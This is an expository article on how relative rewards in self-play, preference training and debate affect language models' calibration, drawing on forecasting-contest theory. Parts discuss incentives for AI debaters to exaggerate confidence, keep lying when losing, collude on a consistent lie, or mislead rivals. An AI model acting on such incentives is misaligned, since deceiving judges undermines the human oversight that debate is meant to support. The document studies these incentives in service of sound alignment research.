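# Does scoring models against rivals erode their calibration? Evidence from self-play, preference training and debate

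## Calibration and the ways a model can be scored against rivals

Calibration is how closely the probabilities someone states match how often their claims turn out to be true. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the claims she gives a 70% chance are true. Weather forecasters have measured this for decades, and researchers now measure it in language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model can be right 90% of the time and still leave readers unable to tell which answers are likely to be wrong. Developers rarely publish calibration figures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Llama 3, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include them.

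Developers shape models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. An absolute reward depends only on the output and the fact or standard it is checked against, while a relative reward also depends on how a rival did. The rival may be another model, a copy of the same model, or another of the model's own answers to the same question. A relative reward might teach a model to win without teaching it how likely it is to be right. Whether this happens depends not only on the presence of a rival but just as much on whether the reward is based on ground truth (the correct answer or actual outcome) or on a judge's opinion of it.

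### What calibration measures and what it leaves out

In the table below, four invented forecasters give probabilities for the same ten claims, five of which are true.

| Forecaster | Probabilities stated | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% for all ten | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| Bea | 80% for five claims (4 true), 20% for five (1 true) | 80% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
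| Carl | 99% where Bea says 80%, 1% where she says 20% | 80% | 0.19 | 0.8 | 0.196 | −0.93 |
| Dora | 90% for all ten | 50% | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.41 | −1.20 |

Accuracy is the share of claims on which the forecaster leans the right way. Ann, who leans neither way, has to toss a coin. She and Bea are both perfectly calibrated, though Ann knows nothing about the individual claims. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that a guesser who puts 25% on each of four options in a multiple-choice test has no calibration error, despite getting only a quarter of the questions right.

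Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on the gap between confidence and frequency. One sorts the forecasts into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (size of bin ÷ N) × |share true in bin − average probability in bin|

Carl's 99% and 1% bins each have a gap of 0.19, so his overall gap is also 0.19. With real data, the result depends on where one draws the bins, a weakness that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress.

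Unlike Ann, Bea shows discrimination, the ability to separate true claims from false ones, whatever numbers she uses to do it. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim received a higher number than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Bea's ten claims make 25 pairs of one true and one false claim. She orders 16 of them correctly, ties on 8 and gets 1 wrong, so her AUROC is 0.8. Carl's is the same because his numbers put the claims in the same order as hers.

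### Scores that make honesty pay

Neither ECE nor AUROC would serve as a reward by itself. A forecaster can bring her ECE to about zero by repeating the overall base rate, as Ann does, and AUROC does not change when Carl exaggerates. The Brier score and the log score take in both properties. With p for the stated probability of a claim, and y equal to 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false,

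Brier score = average of (p − y)²

log score = average of ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Lower is better for the Brier score and higher is better for the log score. Both are strictly proper scoring rules. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, state the condition for a score S that one wants to be high: if the outcome Y really follows the probabilities q, then for every other report p

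expected S(q, Y) > expected S(p, Y)

so that the best report is the sincere one, and the only best one. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. A forecaster who believes q and reports p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The report has no effect on the second term, and the first vanishes only at p = q.

Plausible scores can fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of a forecasting website, considers a score equal to the probability a person gave to whatever happened. Someone asked whether a fair die will show a six then expects 0.72 for the honest answer of one in six and 0.80 for answering 5%, so understating the chance raises the expected score. A log-based score removes this incentive. On the site's own scale, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and reports 80% gets +68 if it happens and −132 if it doesn't,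 for an expected score of 28. If she reports 90%, she gets +85 or −232, for an expected score of about 22.

The same report is best under every strictly proper score, but these scores can rank the other reports differently. Carl beats Ann on the Brier score but loses to her on the log score, which penalizes confident errors much more heavily.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that strictly proper scores split into a calibration part and a discrimination part for forecasts over any finite set of outcomes. In the notation of Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, the expected score, counted as a penalty, is

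score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

where uncertainty is the penalty for always reporting the base rate. Carl's 0.196 is 0.036 − 0.09 + 0.25. Dora's 0.41 is 0.16 − 0 + 0.25. They both look overconfident, but Carl has something to subtract and Dora has nothing.

### Where one might read a model's belief

A person can say what she believes. With a language model there are several places to look, and they need not agree.

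A model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter B is therefore one possible measure of the model's confidence in answer B. For free-form answers, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) drew 50 responses to each question and counted how often the same answer appeared, even when the wording differed. A simpler method is to ask the model how sure it is and use the number it writes, called its stated confidence. An estimate can also come from a separate estimator. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) added a value head, an extra output of the network, and trained it to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. A judge model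 that grades finished answers also produces an estimate, but this is the judge's confidence and may differ from any measure taken from the model that answered.

There is good reason to take token probabilities seriously in a base model, which has only learned to predict text, because its training loss is the log score with the sign reversed. In an example from Nakkiran and colleagues, a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on 60% of them. Lowering the probability of the answers it rates most likely on that set would reduce the loss, and training should find such an easy improvement. They prove that this kind of calibration is equivalent to having no such improvement left. It is an assumption that training finds these improvements, but a plausible one, since nearly all the base models they tested were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. However, their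 argument depends on the log loss, and they see no reason to expect calibration once developers have trained a model on rewards.

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, use a biased coin to explain why a trained model's token probabilities can look overconfident. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model earns 1 point for each correct call. If the model calls heads with probability π, it expects 0.6π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.2π points, which is highest when π is 1. A model that has learned this will write "heads" with near certainty. That probability describes its policy for answering, and the model may still represent the chance of heads as 60%. In practice, developers add a penalty for straying far from the base model, so π seldom reaches 1. Wagner and Abend conclude that much of what the literature calls overconfidence in token probabilities is a category error.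 Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, had already found that models lose some of their ability to predict arbitrary text after RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer people prefer).

The argument is right about what reward training optimizes, but it doesn't show that token probabilities become uninformative afterwards. Some of the evidence below indicates that they remain informative.

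Stated confidence avoids the coin problem in principle, because "60%" can itself be the correct thing to write. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found it better calibrated than token probabilities in several closed models of the time, with mixed results for the open Llama-2-70B-Chat. But training also shapes the number a model writes, and nothing keeps that number accurate unless a reward scores it. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that rewarding only right answers gives a model reason to guess when unsure. It also describes a variant in which the model writes a confidence next to its answer and a proper scoring rule is applied to that confidence.

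### Five kinds of relative reward

The simplest relative reward subtracts a rival's score from one's own. Metaculus does this with its Peer score, which is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. This reward is fully relative, since the Peer scores on each question add up to zero, but it still favors honest forecasts. A forecaster's report doesn't affect the others' log scores, so she maximizes her expected Peer score by maximizing her own expected log score, which she does by reporting what she believes.

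Standardization goes a step further. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training method, compares several answers by one model to one question and turns each reward R into

(R − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The subtraction is harmless for the reason just given. But Ye and colleagues prove that the division can make the best-scoring report differ from the honest one, because the spread of a group's scores can vary with the outcome.

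Rewarding attempts by rank discards how much better one was than another. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended tasks such as planning a trip. A judge model ran a tournament among N attempts, and each attempt's reward was 1 − rank ÷ (N − 1), counting the winner's rank as 0. With eight attempts, the best gets 1, the runner-up 0.86 and the last 0, however close they were. They used ranks because, when the judge scored attempts one at a time, the scores crowded into a narrow band, say 0.8 to 0.9, and noise swamped the differences. A winner-take-all contest is the extreme case of rewarding rank, and it can reward exaggeration.

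A pairwise preference records only which of two answers is better. Preference training uses these comparisons either to train a reward model, as in RLHF, or to train the language model directly, as in DPO (Direct Preference Optimization).

In debate training, models argue against each other and a judge's verdict sets the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), one player, Alice, solved a mathematics problem and another, Bob, criticized the solution. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. These numbers are rewards for persuading the judge, not probability estimates, and neither player ever has to state a probability.

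Each kind can rest on ground truth or on opinion. Two of the examples here are invented to fill their cells.

| Relative reward | Resting on ground truth | Resting on a judge's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's score subtracted | The Peer score of Metaculus | An essay's mark minus a rival essay's mark (invented) |
| Group's scores standardized | Event forecasts scored against the outcome, in a comparison run by Ye and colleagues | Travel plans with marks from a judge model, the baseline of Zhang and colleagues |
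| Prize for rank | A place on a tournament leaderboard at Metaculus | The tournament of travel plans by Zhang and colleagues |
| Pairwise preference | An answer key picks the better of two answers (invented) | A judge model picks the better of two solutions, a side experiment of Kenton and colleagues |
| Verdict in a debate | Bob earns reward when the judge reaches the true verdict, another side experiment of Kenton and colleagues | Alice and Bob split the judge's votes, the main experiment of Kenton and colleagues |

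Real schemes combine features of different rows. Zhang and colleagues standardize their rank rewards before using them. Metaculus ranks its tournament forecasters by total Peer score but divides the prize money in proportion to the square of that total, so margins also count. Schemes in the ground-truth column don't guarantee calibration either. A model trained on pairs of answers labeled with an answer key learns to prefer the right one, but this training doesn't involve probabilities.

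### Three kinds of damage

If a model comes out of training with bad probabilities, the next thing to find out is what went wrong with them.

Carl's distortion is reversible. Anyone who has seen his record can read his 99% as 80% and his 1% as 20%, which recovers Bea's forecasts exactly. Kadavath and colleagues found something similar in models trained with RLHF. The models' token probabilities looked miscalibrated, but a single temperature adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. The adjustment divides the scores behind the probabilities by one constant, so it leaves the options in the same order. Xiao and colleagues reduced the ECE of preference-trained models from 14–20% to 2–7%, but they did so by training the models further on questions with known answers. The models may have learned something new from that training, so this is weaker evidence that they had the information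 all along.

Dora's forecasts have lost information. Reading her 90% as 50% fully corrects her ECE, but it makes her forecasts the same as Ann's, because no relabelling can recover distinctions that her numbers don't contain. ECE alone doesn't measure this loss, and some recalibration methods cause it. Resin re-examined a method that sorts an image classifier's probabilities into bins and replaces each with the frequency observed in its bin. On a 100-class image set, it cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score by more than nine tenths, but it also cut the discrimination part by four fifths, and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. A smoother relabelling that respected the order of the probabilities kept discrimination intact and accuracy at 77.3%, but improved calibration much less.

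*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning on coding problems, a language model's stated confidence clusters on a few values shared by right and wrong answers. The model may still have information about which answers are right, since the same work obtained better calibration by reading and training the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead. Showing that this information is permanently lost would require checking more than one measure of confidence.

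The reward also leaves some of a model's beliefs unscored. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) notes that misclassification error is a proper score but not a strictly proper one, because it depends only on which side of one half the probability falls. A forecaster who believes 51% gets the same score for reporting 99%. Rewards for right answers, preferred answers and won debates share this gap. A model could receive the same reward whether it had an excellent sense of its own odds or none at all, and removing the rival would not change this, because the model's report of its odds would still go unscored. The value head of Kadavath and colleagues is one way to check whether unscored knowledge exists, since it trains a new output on the model's actual record. On kinds of question outside its training, it still partly distinguished what the model knew from what it did not, but its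 probabilities were badly calibrated.

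## Theory of forecasting contests: when beating a rival rewards exaggeration

The argument that subtracting rivals' scores keeps Peer scores honest holds for any strictly proper score. Write S(r, Y) for a forecaster's score when she reports r and the outcome is Y, and S(s, Y) for the score of a rival who reports s. Her expected reward is

E[S(r, Y) − S(s, Y)] = E[S(r, Y)] − E[S(s, Y)]

and the last term doesn't contain r, so her best report is the same as without the rival.

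Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, built a payment scheme on this fact by subtracting from each forecaster's payment the average payment to all the others. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, prove that a forecaster still does best by reporting honestly when her rivals' reports are correlated with the outcome, as any competent rival's would be, provided her own report does not change theirs. The rivals may even be much better informed than she is.

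Suppose a forecaster on Metaculus believes an event is 70% likely, and two others have reported 50% and 90%. If she reports 70%, her Peer score will be about +4 if the event happens and +29 if it doesn't, so her expected score is about 12. If she reports 90%, she will get about +29 if the event happens and −80 if it doesn't, so her expected score is about −4. Better rivals would lower all of these scores, but 70% would still be her best report.

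Comparing forecasters' scores by division is less safe than comparing them by subtraction. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters competing for one prize. Each is scored as 1 minus her Brier penalty, and her chance of winning is her score divided by the sum of both scores. One forecaster believes the event is 50% likely, and the other always reports 100%. If the event fails, the second scores zero and the first wins almost regardless of what she reported. Her report matters only if the event happens, so she benefits from reporting a probability above 50%. Reporting 80% instead of 50% raises her chance of winning from 71% to 74%. The standardization in GRPO also uses division and has the same weakness.

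### A prize for first place

Now suppose two forecasters both think an event is 70% likely, and the one with the lower Brier penalty wins the entire prize. A coin toss settles ties. The table shows what one forecaster can expect if the other honestly reports 70%.

| Her report | Chance of winning | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.220 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 71% | 0.70 | 0.2101 |
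| 100% | 0.70 | 0.300 |

If her rival reports 70%, any higher report wins whenever the event happens. Moving her own report from 70% to 71% barely reduces her accuracy and raises her chance of winning by 20 percentage points. But her rival can reason the same way and report 72%, which makes 73% attractive, and so on. The reports stop rising only when both reach 100%. At that point, a lower report would win only if the event did not happen, which has a probability of 0.3, while staying at 100% wins half the time.

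Neither forecaster has gained anything, since each still has an even chance of winning, but the expected Brier penalty has risen from 0.21 to 0.30. Across many such forecasts, only 70% of the events given 100% will come true. If both forecasters also report 100% for events they consider 90% likely, readers can no longer tell those events from the 70% ones. The published forecasts have then lost discrimination as well as calibration, although both forecasters still know which events are more likely.

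This contest scores both forecasters against the actual outcome with a strictly proper rule, but that isn't enough to keep their reports honest. Whether honesty is their best strategy depends on how the contest turns scores into rewards.

With more rivals, an honest forecaster may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a fair coin and three forecasters who report a 50%, 90% and 10% chance of heads. The first is exactly right but cannot win, because one of the others will always be closer to the outcome. She can raise her chance of winning from zero to one half by reporting 0% or 100% instead.

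No scoring rule fully fixes this. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the reports and outcomes alone determine a contest's winner, without randomness, the contest can never make the honest report strictly better than all others. With one yes-or-no event and the rivals' reports fixed, a report can win under both outcomes, only one, only the other, or neither. There are infinitely many possible reports and only these four patterns, so some different reports must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster whose belief matches one of these reports loses nothing by submitting another that wins in the same cases.

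### Undoing the exaggeration

Most forecasters care about accuracy as well as rank. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modeled two forecasters who each want both a good proper score and a bonus for beating the other. In this model, the best response to an honest rival is typically to report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than one believes. The paper also studies the equilibrium, in which each forecaster's reporting strategy is the best response to the other's.

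A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the best response works. Give winning a weight of w and the Brier score a weight of 1 − w. Suppose the honest rival's report is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and is unrelated to the outcome. A report of r then wins with probability r if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't. For a forecaster who believes p, each small increase in r adds to her chance of winning at the rate 2p − 1, while straying from her belief costs her (r − p)² on the Brier score. She does best with

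r = 0.5 + (p − 0.5) ÷ (1 − w)

or with 0 or 1 if the formula goes past them. When w is 0.2, she reports 75% for a belief of 70% and 87.5% for a belief of 80%. At a belief of 90% she reaches 100%, and she reports 100% for everything above that as well.

A decision maker who knows this can correct for it by reading 75% as 70%, just as Carl's 99% could be read as 80% in the earlier example. Lichtendahl and Winkler say of their own model that exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, but a decision maker who adjusts properly can still be well calibrated. In the simplified version, this is true even for reports of 100%. If the beliefs behind those reports are spread evenly between 90% and 100%, she can read each report as 95%, and about 95% of the events will happen. But she can't tell which events the forecaster thought were 91% likely and which 99%, so the correction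 doesn't restore the discrimination lost when different beliefs lead to the same report.

She also has to know how much the forecaster cares about winning. A report of 75% reflects a belief of 70% when w is 0.2 and 75% when w is zero. She can work this out from a long record by checking how often the forecaster's 75% claims come true. But the record is a good guide only while the forecaster exaggerates to the same degree, which could change if the rivals or the prize change.

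Economists have studied similar contests for forecasts of a quantity, such as next year's growth. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, showed that winner-take-all contests spread forecasts too far apart in equilibrium. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, give a formula for the equilibrium forecast in a contest with very many entrants. Suppose public information points to growth of 2%, a forecaster's private information points to 4%, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 3%. In the contest equilibrium, she puts a weight of 0.618 on her private information instead of 0.5 and announces about 3.24%. Moving slightly from 3% away from the crowd hardly reduces her chance of being right, but it reduces the number of people she would have to share the prize with. An observer who knows the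 model can work out her honest forecast of 3% from the 3.24% she announces.

Concern for reputation gives the same forecaster the opposite incentive, to move her forecast toward the consensus. If she announces 3% and people take it at face value, they will infer that her private information pointed to 4%. She expects growth of 3%, so she expects that information to look wrong by a full percentage point. If she announces 2.5% instead, they will infer private information of 3%, which she expects to be exactly right. But people who understand this incentive won't take her forecast at face value. In the equilibrium that Marinovic and colleagues describe for forecasters who care only about reputation, she can credibly convey whether her information lies above or below the consensus, but not how far, and no correction to her forecast can recover that distance.

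Field studies of financial analysts offer some support for the reputation theory. In the studies Marinovic and colleagues review, less experienced analysts tend to stay closer to the consensus, as the theory predicts for people who still have a reputation to earn. Analysts also herd more when uncertainty is greater and when the event is further away. Similar forecasts alone are weak evidence of strategy, since analysts who read the same news will honestly agree, but shared news doesn't as easily explain the differences by experience. Competition between forecasters therefore doesn't always produce exaggeration, because its effect depends on whether the reward goes to the single best forecast or to looking well informed.

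Exaggeration can even help someone who averages many forecasts. In the growth example, suppose that the forecasters' private information is right on average because their errors cancel out. The average honest forecast is then only halfway from the public 2% to the truth, because every forecaster gives weight to the same public information. The average contest forecast is about 62% of the way from 2% to the truth. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and two coauthors that exaggeration can improve a simple average, but add that better methods of combining forecasts usually beat a simple average and can make good use of honest reports.

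### Whether many events restore honesty

Contests usually cover many events, and forecasters have long assumed that strategy matters little in the long run. A good argument supports this assumption, but there is an important exception.

When two forecasters compete over a hundred events, any one event can change the difference between their scores by at most one point. The other 99 will have left one forecaster ahead by an uncertain amount. If that uncertainty is several points wide, each extra hundredth of a point on the remaining event adds about equally to the chance of winning. Maximizing the chance of winning is then nearly the same as maximizing the expected score, which a forecaster does by reporting honestly. In the single-event contest there was no such uncertainty, so even a tiny edge decided the winner.

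Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, turned this argument into a theorem. Suppose a forecaster's chance of winning, as a function of the score difference on one event, stays within ε of a straight line with slope β. The forecaster's best report is then within √(2ε/β) of their belief. Monroe and colleagues expect this bound to shrink with the fourth root of the number of events, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many events. The theorem covers two forecasters who are unsure of each other's reports and who each put their own chance of winning roughly between 20% and 80%.

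With enough events, that last condition can fail. Suppose one forecaster is better by 0.01 points per event on average, and luck moves the difference by about 0.2 points per event. After 100 events, her expected lead is 1 point and the typical effect of luck is 2 points. After 10,000 events, her expected lead is 100 points and the typical effect of luck is only 20, so the weaker forecaster has practically no chance of winning. The number of events has to be large enough that each one has little effect on the result, but small enough that either forecaster could still win.

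A forecaster who is far ahead has a reason to understate her confidence. Monroe and colleagues consider a contest to predict biased coins, in which one forecaster knows each coin's bias and the others know nothing and report 50%. Suppose each coin has a 90% chance of landing on the side she favors. If she reports 90%, she beats the others whenever more than 70% of the coins land her way. If she reports 70%, she needs only more than 60%. The lower report reduces her expected score but makes her more likely to win. Monroe and colleagues prove that no equilibrium in this setting is close to honest, however many coins there are.

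This refutes the general claim that more events make forecasters honest, but the incentive to hedge in the example is small. With 32 coins and honest rivals, reporting 90% already wins about 99.92% of the time, and reporting 70% raises that to just over 99.999%. The possible gain shrinks further as the number of coins grows. A forecaster who cared at all about her actual score would have little reason to hedge.

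Large fields of competitors are probably a bigger problem. A good forecaster among hundreds has to beat the luckiest of the others, so her chance of winning is small and a more variable score improves it. Monroe and colleagues conjecture that honesty breaks down again once the leading group has more than two members. The best-documented case, which fits this pattern, is Andrew Landgraf's win in a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict a college basketball tournament. As Witkowski and colleagues recount, he said afterwards that he had modeled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, and searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. The 442 entrants forecast all 2,278 possible pairings of 68 teams, but a knockout tournament of that size has only 67 games, so luck could play a large part in the result. Landgraf's account shows that strategic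 forecasting happens and can win, but not how common it is.

### Contests that reward honesty

The simplest remedy is to pay every forecaster her score, or her score minus the others' average. Organizers often avoid this because one large prize attracts more attention and is easier to pay out. Neither reason applies to training a model, where the reward is not money, so a developer who can check the model's forecasts against outcomes can use the difference in scores directly as the reward.

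Where there has to be a single prize, one can turn scores into lottery tickets. The mechanism that Witkowski and colleagues call ELF gives each of n forecasters a chance of winning equal to

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

with scores between 0 and 1. These chances always add up to one, and the subtraction argument applies to them directly. In the 70% contest, a forecaster who reports 100% against an honest rival now lowers her chance of winning from 50% to 45.5%.

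The drawback is that luck largely decides who wins. With n forecasters, the formula caps anyone's chance of winning at 2/n, so the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time. A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honest reporting is still the best strategy if the forecasters regard the events as independent, and over enough events the best forecaster will almost certainly win.

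Frongillo and colleagues showed that the number of events this version needs to find a nearly best forecaster grows like n log n. If everyone were honest, picking the highest total would need a number that grows only like log n. They found another mechanism that matches this slower growth, based on a family of learning algorithms called "follow the regularized leader". It also draws the winner at random, but each forecaster's chance of winning rises smoothly with her total score, so no single event can change it much. This has the same effect as the uncertainty about the lead in a long contest between equals. Forecasters may still shade their reports a little, but if a report is more than a small distance from a forecaster's belief, some other report gives her a better chance of winning whatever her rivals do.

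In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write that they know of no major contest that has used either mechanism, and suggest that organizers dislike leaving the winner to chance. They attribute the incentive problem to noise in the outcomes. An event with a 5% chance sometimes happens, and someone who sensibly reported 6% then gets a terrible score. If organizers could score reports against the true probability instead, forecasters in the 70% contest would have no reason to exaggerate, because no report could beat 70%. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under such scoring for a broad class of beliefs, even when the forecaster with the best score wins the whole prize.

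Since nobody knows the true probabilities, WOMAC estimates them from other contestants' forecasts. Its designers' preferred version scores each forecaster against the average forecast of her most accurate peers, typically the top 5%, judged by actual outcomes. In data from two forecasting tournaments, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, these scores predicted accuracy on other questions better than the usual scores did. This is good evidence that WOMAC identifies skill more reliably. The evidence that it encourages honesty is weaker, because the proof covers the ideal contest and not WOMAC itself, and we can't tell from old data how people would respond to new incentives. A forecaster might try to guess what the best forecasters will say instead of reporting her own view. Srinivasan and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a problem because outcomes determine whose forecasts count.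 But the target still depends partly on opinion, so an error shared by the top forecasters would count as correct on that question.

Metaculus bases tournament prizes on squared Peer totals, a compromise that involves no lottery. A negative total earns nothing. Squaring rewards risk somewhat, because the average of a squared total equals the square of its average plus its variance. A forecaster with a large expected total would lose more by giving up expected score than she would gain from the extra variance. Variance matters more for someone near zero, who is also protected from losses because negative totals count as nothing. Metaculus therefore calls the method "effectively proper" for the top quarter of forecasters when there are many independent questions, but acknowledges that those near zero might win slightly more by exaggerating.

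### Keeping information back

Subtracting a rival's score from a forecaster's own still gives her a reason to report her true probabilities, but it also gives her a reason to withhold information from rivals. The proof treated the rival's report as fixed, but on a website with a comment section, a forecaster can change what her rivals report by telling them what she knows.

Suppose a forecaster has good reason to think an event is 90% likely, while her only rival reports 50%. Her expected Peer score is about +37. If she explains her reasoning and the rival moves to 90%, it falls to zero. If she misleads the rival into reporting 30%, it rises to about +79. She reports 90% in all three cases and is perfectly calibrated. The Peer score is proper and depends on actual outcomes, but it still gives her an incentive to conceal her reasoning or deceive her rival. That incentive comes entirely from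 the comparison with the rival, since an absolute log score would give her the same expected reward in all three cases.

Forecasts also reveal information by themselves. Metaculus notes that its Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, is much better than most individual forecasters, so copying it could earn a decent score. Metaculus therefore hides this median for an initial period on many tournament questions. This also brings the contest closer to the assumption behind the subtraction argument, because rivals can't react to a forecast they can't see, even as part of a median. But hiding the median doesn't encourage people to share their reasons. To induce that kind of cooperation, Lichtendahl and Winkler proposed joint scoring rules, based on the idea of forecasters sharing business, and showed that these rules are strictly proper.

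## Theory of debate: what a win says about truth and about probability

Forecasting contests need an outcome to score against, but some questions have no outcome that people can check. A long proof, for example, may be too hard for the person who asked for it to verify. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models on such questions by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. Debate is meant to bring out the models' reasoning, because each gains by showing what is wrong with the other's argument, whereas a Peer score gives forecasters a reason to keep their reasoning from rivals.

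### The game and its equilibrium

In a debate, two players, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides who said the most true and useful things. That player wins and the other loses. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on vacation, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument and leaves out all other considerations. If both players pick their strongest replies, the judge can learn from that line which side would win on the others.

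The proposal rests on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, Irving and colleagues hope that both players will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium of the game.

According to a theorem, an idealized judge with limited time can use debate to settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which covers problems that need a moderate amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. For example, suppose Alice says that there are 78,498 primes below one million, 41,538 of them below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, and after about twenty rounds a single number is left. The judge can test whether that number is prime, having done about twenty easy steps instead of a million. The theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes on the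 small steps and that the players have unlimited computing power.

So under strong assumptions, the equilibrium argument shows that the verdict will be correct, but not that the players will be calibrated. Bob wins the prime debate by pointing to the half that is wrong, whether he is 60% or 99% sure of it.

Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a player who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Where a case combines many weak pieces of evidence, they suggest that players state their confidence in each point, so that a rival can attack a weak point only if the stated confidence is too high. But they add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. They also leave open how to debate a random process. One player could describe a chain of events in which each step is plausible but the end result is extremely unlikely, and the other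 might have no single step to attack.

Another objection, from the forum post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, is that a dishonest player who is losing a zero-sum debate has reason to keep attacking honest arguments for even a slim chance of winning. If every argument, honest or not, has some reply that initially convinces the judge, honesty may not be the only equilibrium. The post proposes a scoring rule under which players score higher for conceding than for continuing to lie. Irving and colleagues had been wary of giving up the zero-sum rule because two players who can both gain might agree on a consistent lie.

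### What the judge's probability pays for

The judge can give a probability r that Alice's answer is right instead of naming a winner. Alice then receives r and Bob receives 1 − r. Kenton and colleagues used this kind of reward when they split the judge's votes between their players. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a version that differs only in its zero point, so a judge who is 75% confident in one side gives that side a small gain and the other a small loss.

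Suppose Alice believes her answer has a 60% chance of being right, and her reward is the probability the judge finally assigns to it. If she reports 60%, the judge settles on 60% and she receives 0.6. If she sounds certain, the judge settles on 80% and she receives 0.8. These rewards would be the same if she believed 40% or 95%, because her belief matters only if it helps her predict the judge.

Even a judge who always discovers the truth doesn't solve this. The reward r is then 1 when Alice is right and 0 when she is wrong, so if she is 60% confident, she expects 0.6 whether she says "60%" or "100%". Under a reward of 1 minus the Brier penalty, she would expect 0.76 for saying "60%" and only 0.6 for saying "100%". A perfect judge gives her a reason to choose the more likely answer, if she is free to choose, but no reason to report how likely it is. The same holds for Bob, whose reward is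 1 minus hers.

Between these extremes, Bob may be able to expose an exaggeration and lower r. Alice then does best to claim as much confidence as she can defend. That equals her real confidence only if Bob can catch every exaggeration, including those about things only Alice knows.

The judge's own probability can be calibrated, and where answers are known, a developer can train a judge with a proper scoring rule. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* names as the goal a calibrated human judge who can avoid serious mistakes. A reader who wants to know how far to trust an answer would then have to use the judge's probability rather than the debater's.

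Rewarding debaters with r instead of rewarding only wins has the advantage of discouraging gambles by the losing side. Suppose the judge gives Alice's side a 40% probability, and she could try a dubious argument with a 45% chance of moving the judge to 60% and a 55% chance of moving the judge to 10%. If the side with more than half wins everything, the argument raises her chance of winning from zero to 45%. If her reward is r, it lowers her expected reward from 0.40 to about 0.33. Irving and colleagues suggest graded scores for this reason, and compare the losing debater to a Go player who starts a large fight when behind. A winner-take-all contest gives forecasters the same incentive to gamble. A graded score removes that incentive, but it still doesn't reward debaters for stating their uncertainty.

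### The better answer and the correct answer

A judge may have to say which of two answers is better, or whether one answer is correct. If exactly one of the two is correct, answering either question also answers the other. Debates often assume that this is the case. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), two copies of a model defend alternative answers and the judge tries to tell which answer is correct.

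Suppose instead that the question is 17 × 24, Alice says 406 and Bob says 480. The right answer is 408. A judge who has to choose may well give Alice 90%, since she is much closer. Over many such debates, the side given 90% might be closer 90% of the time, so the judge would be calibrated about which answer is better, but none of the favored answers would be correct. Whether each answer is correct doesn't depend on what the other player said. Here both are wrong, but rewards of r and 1 − r still give the players one full point between them.

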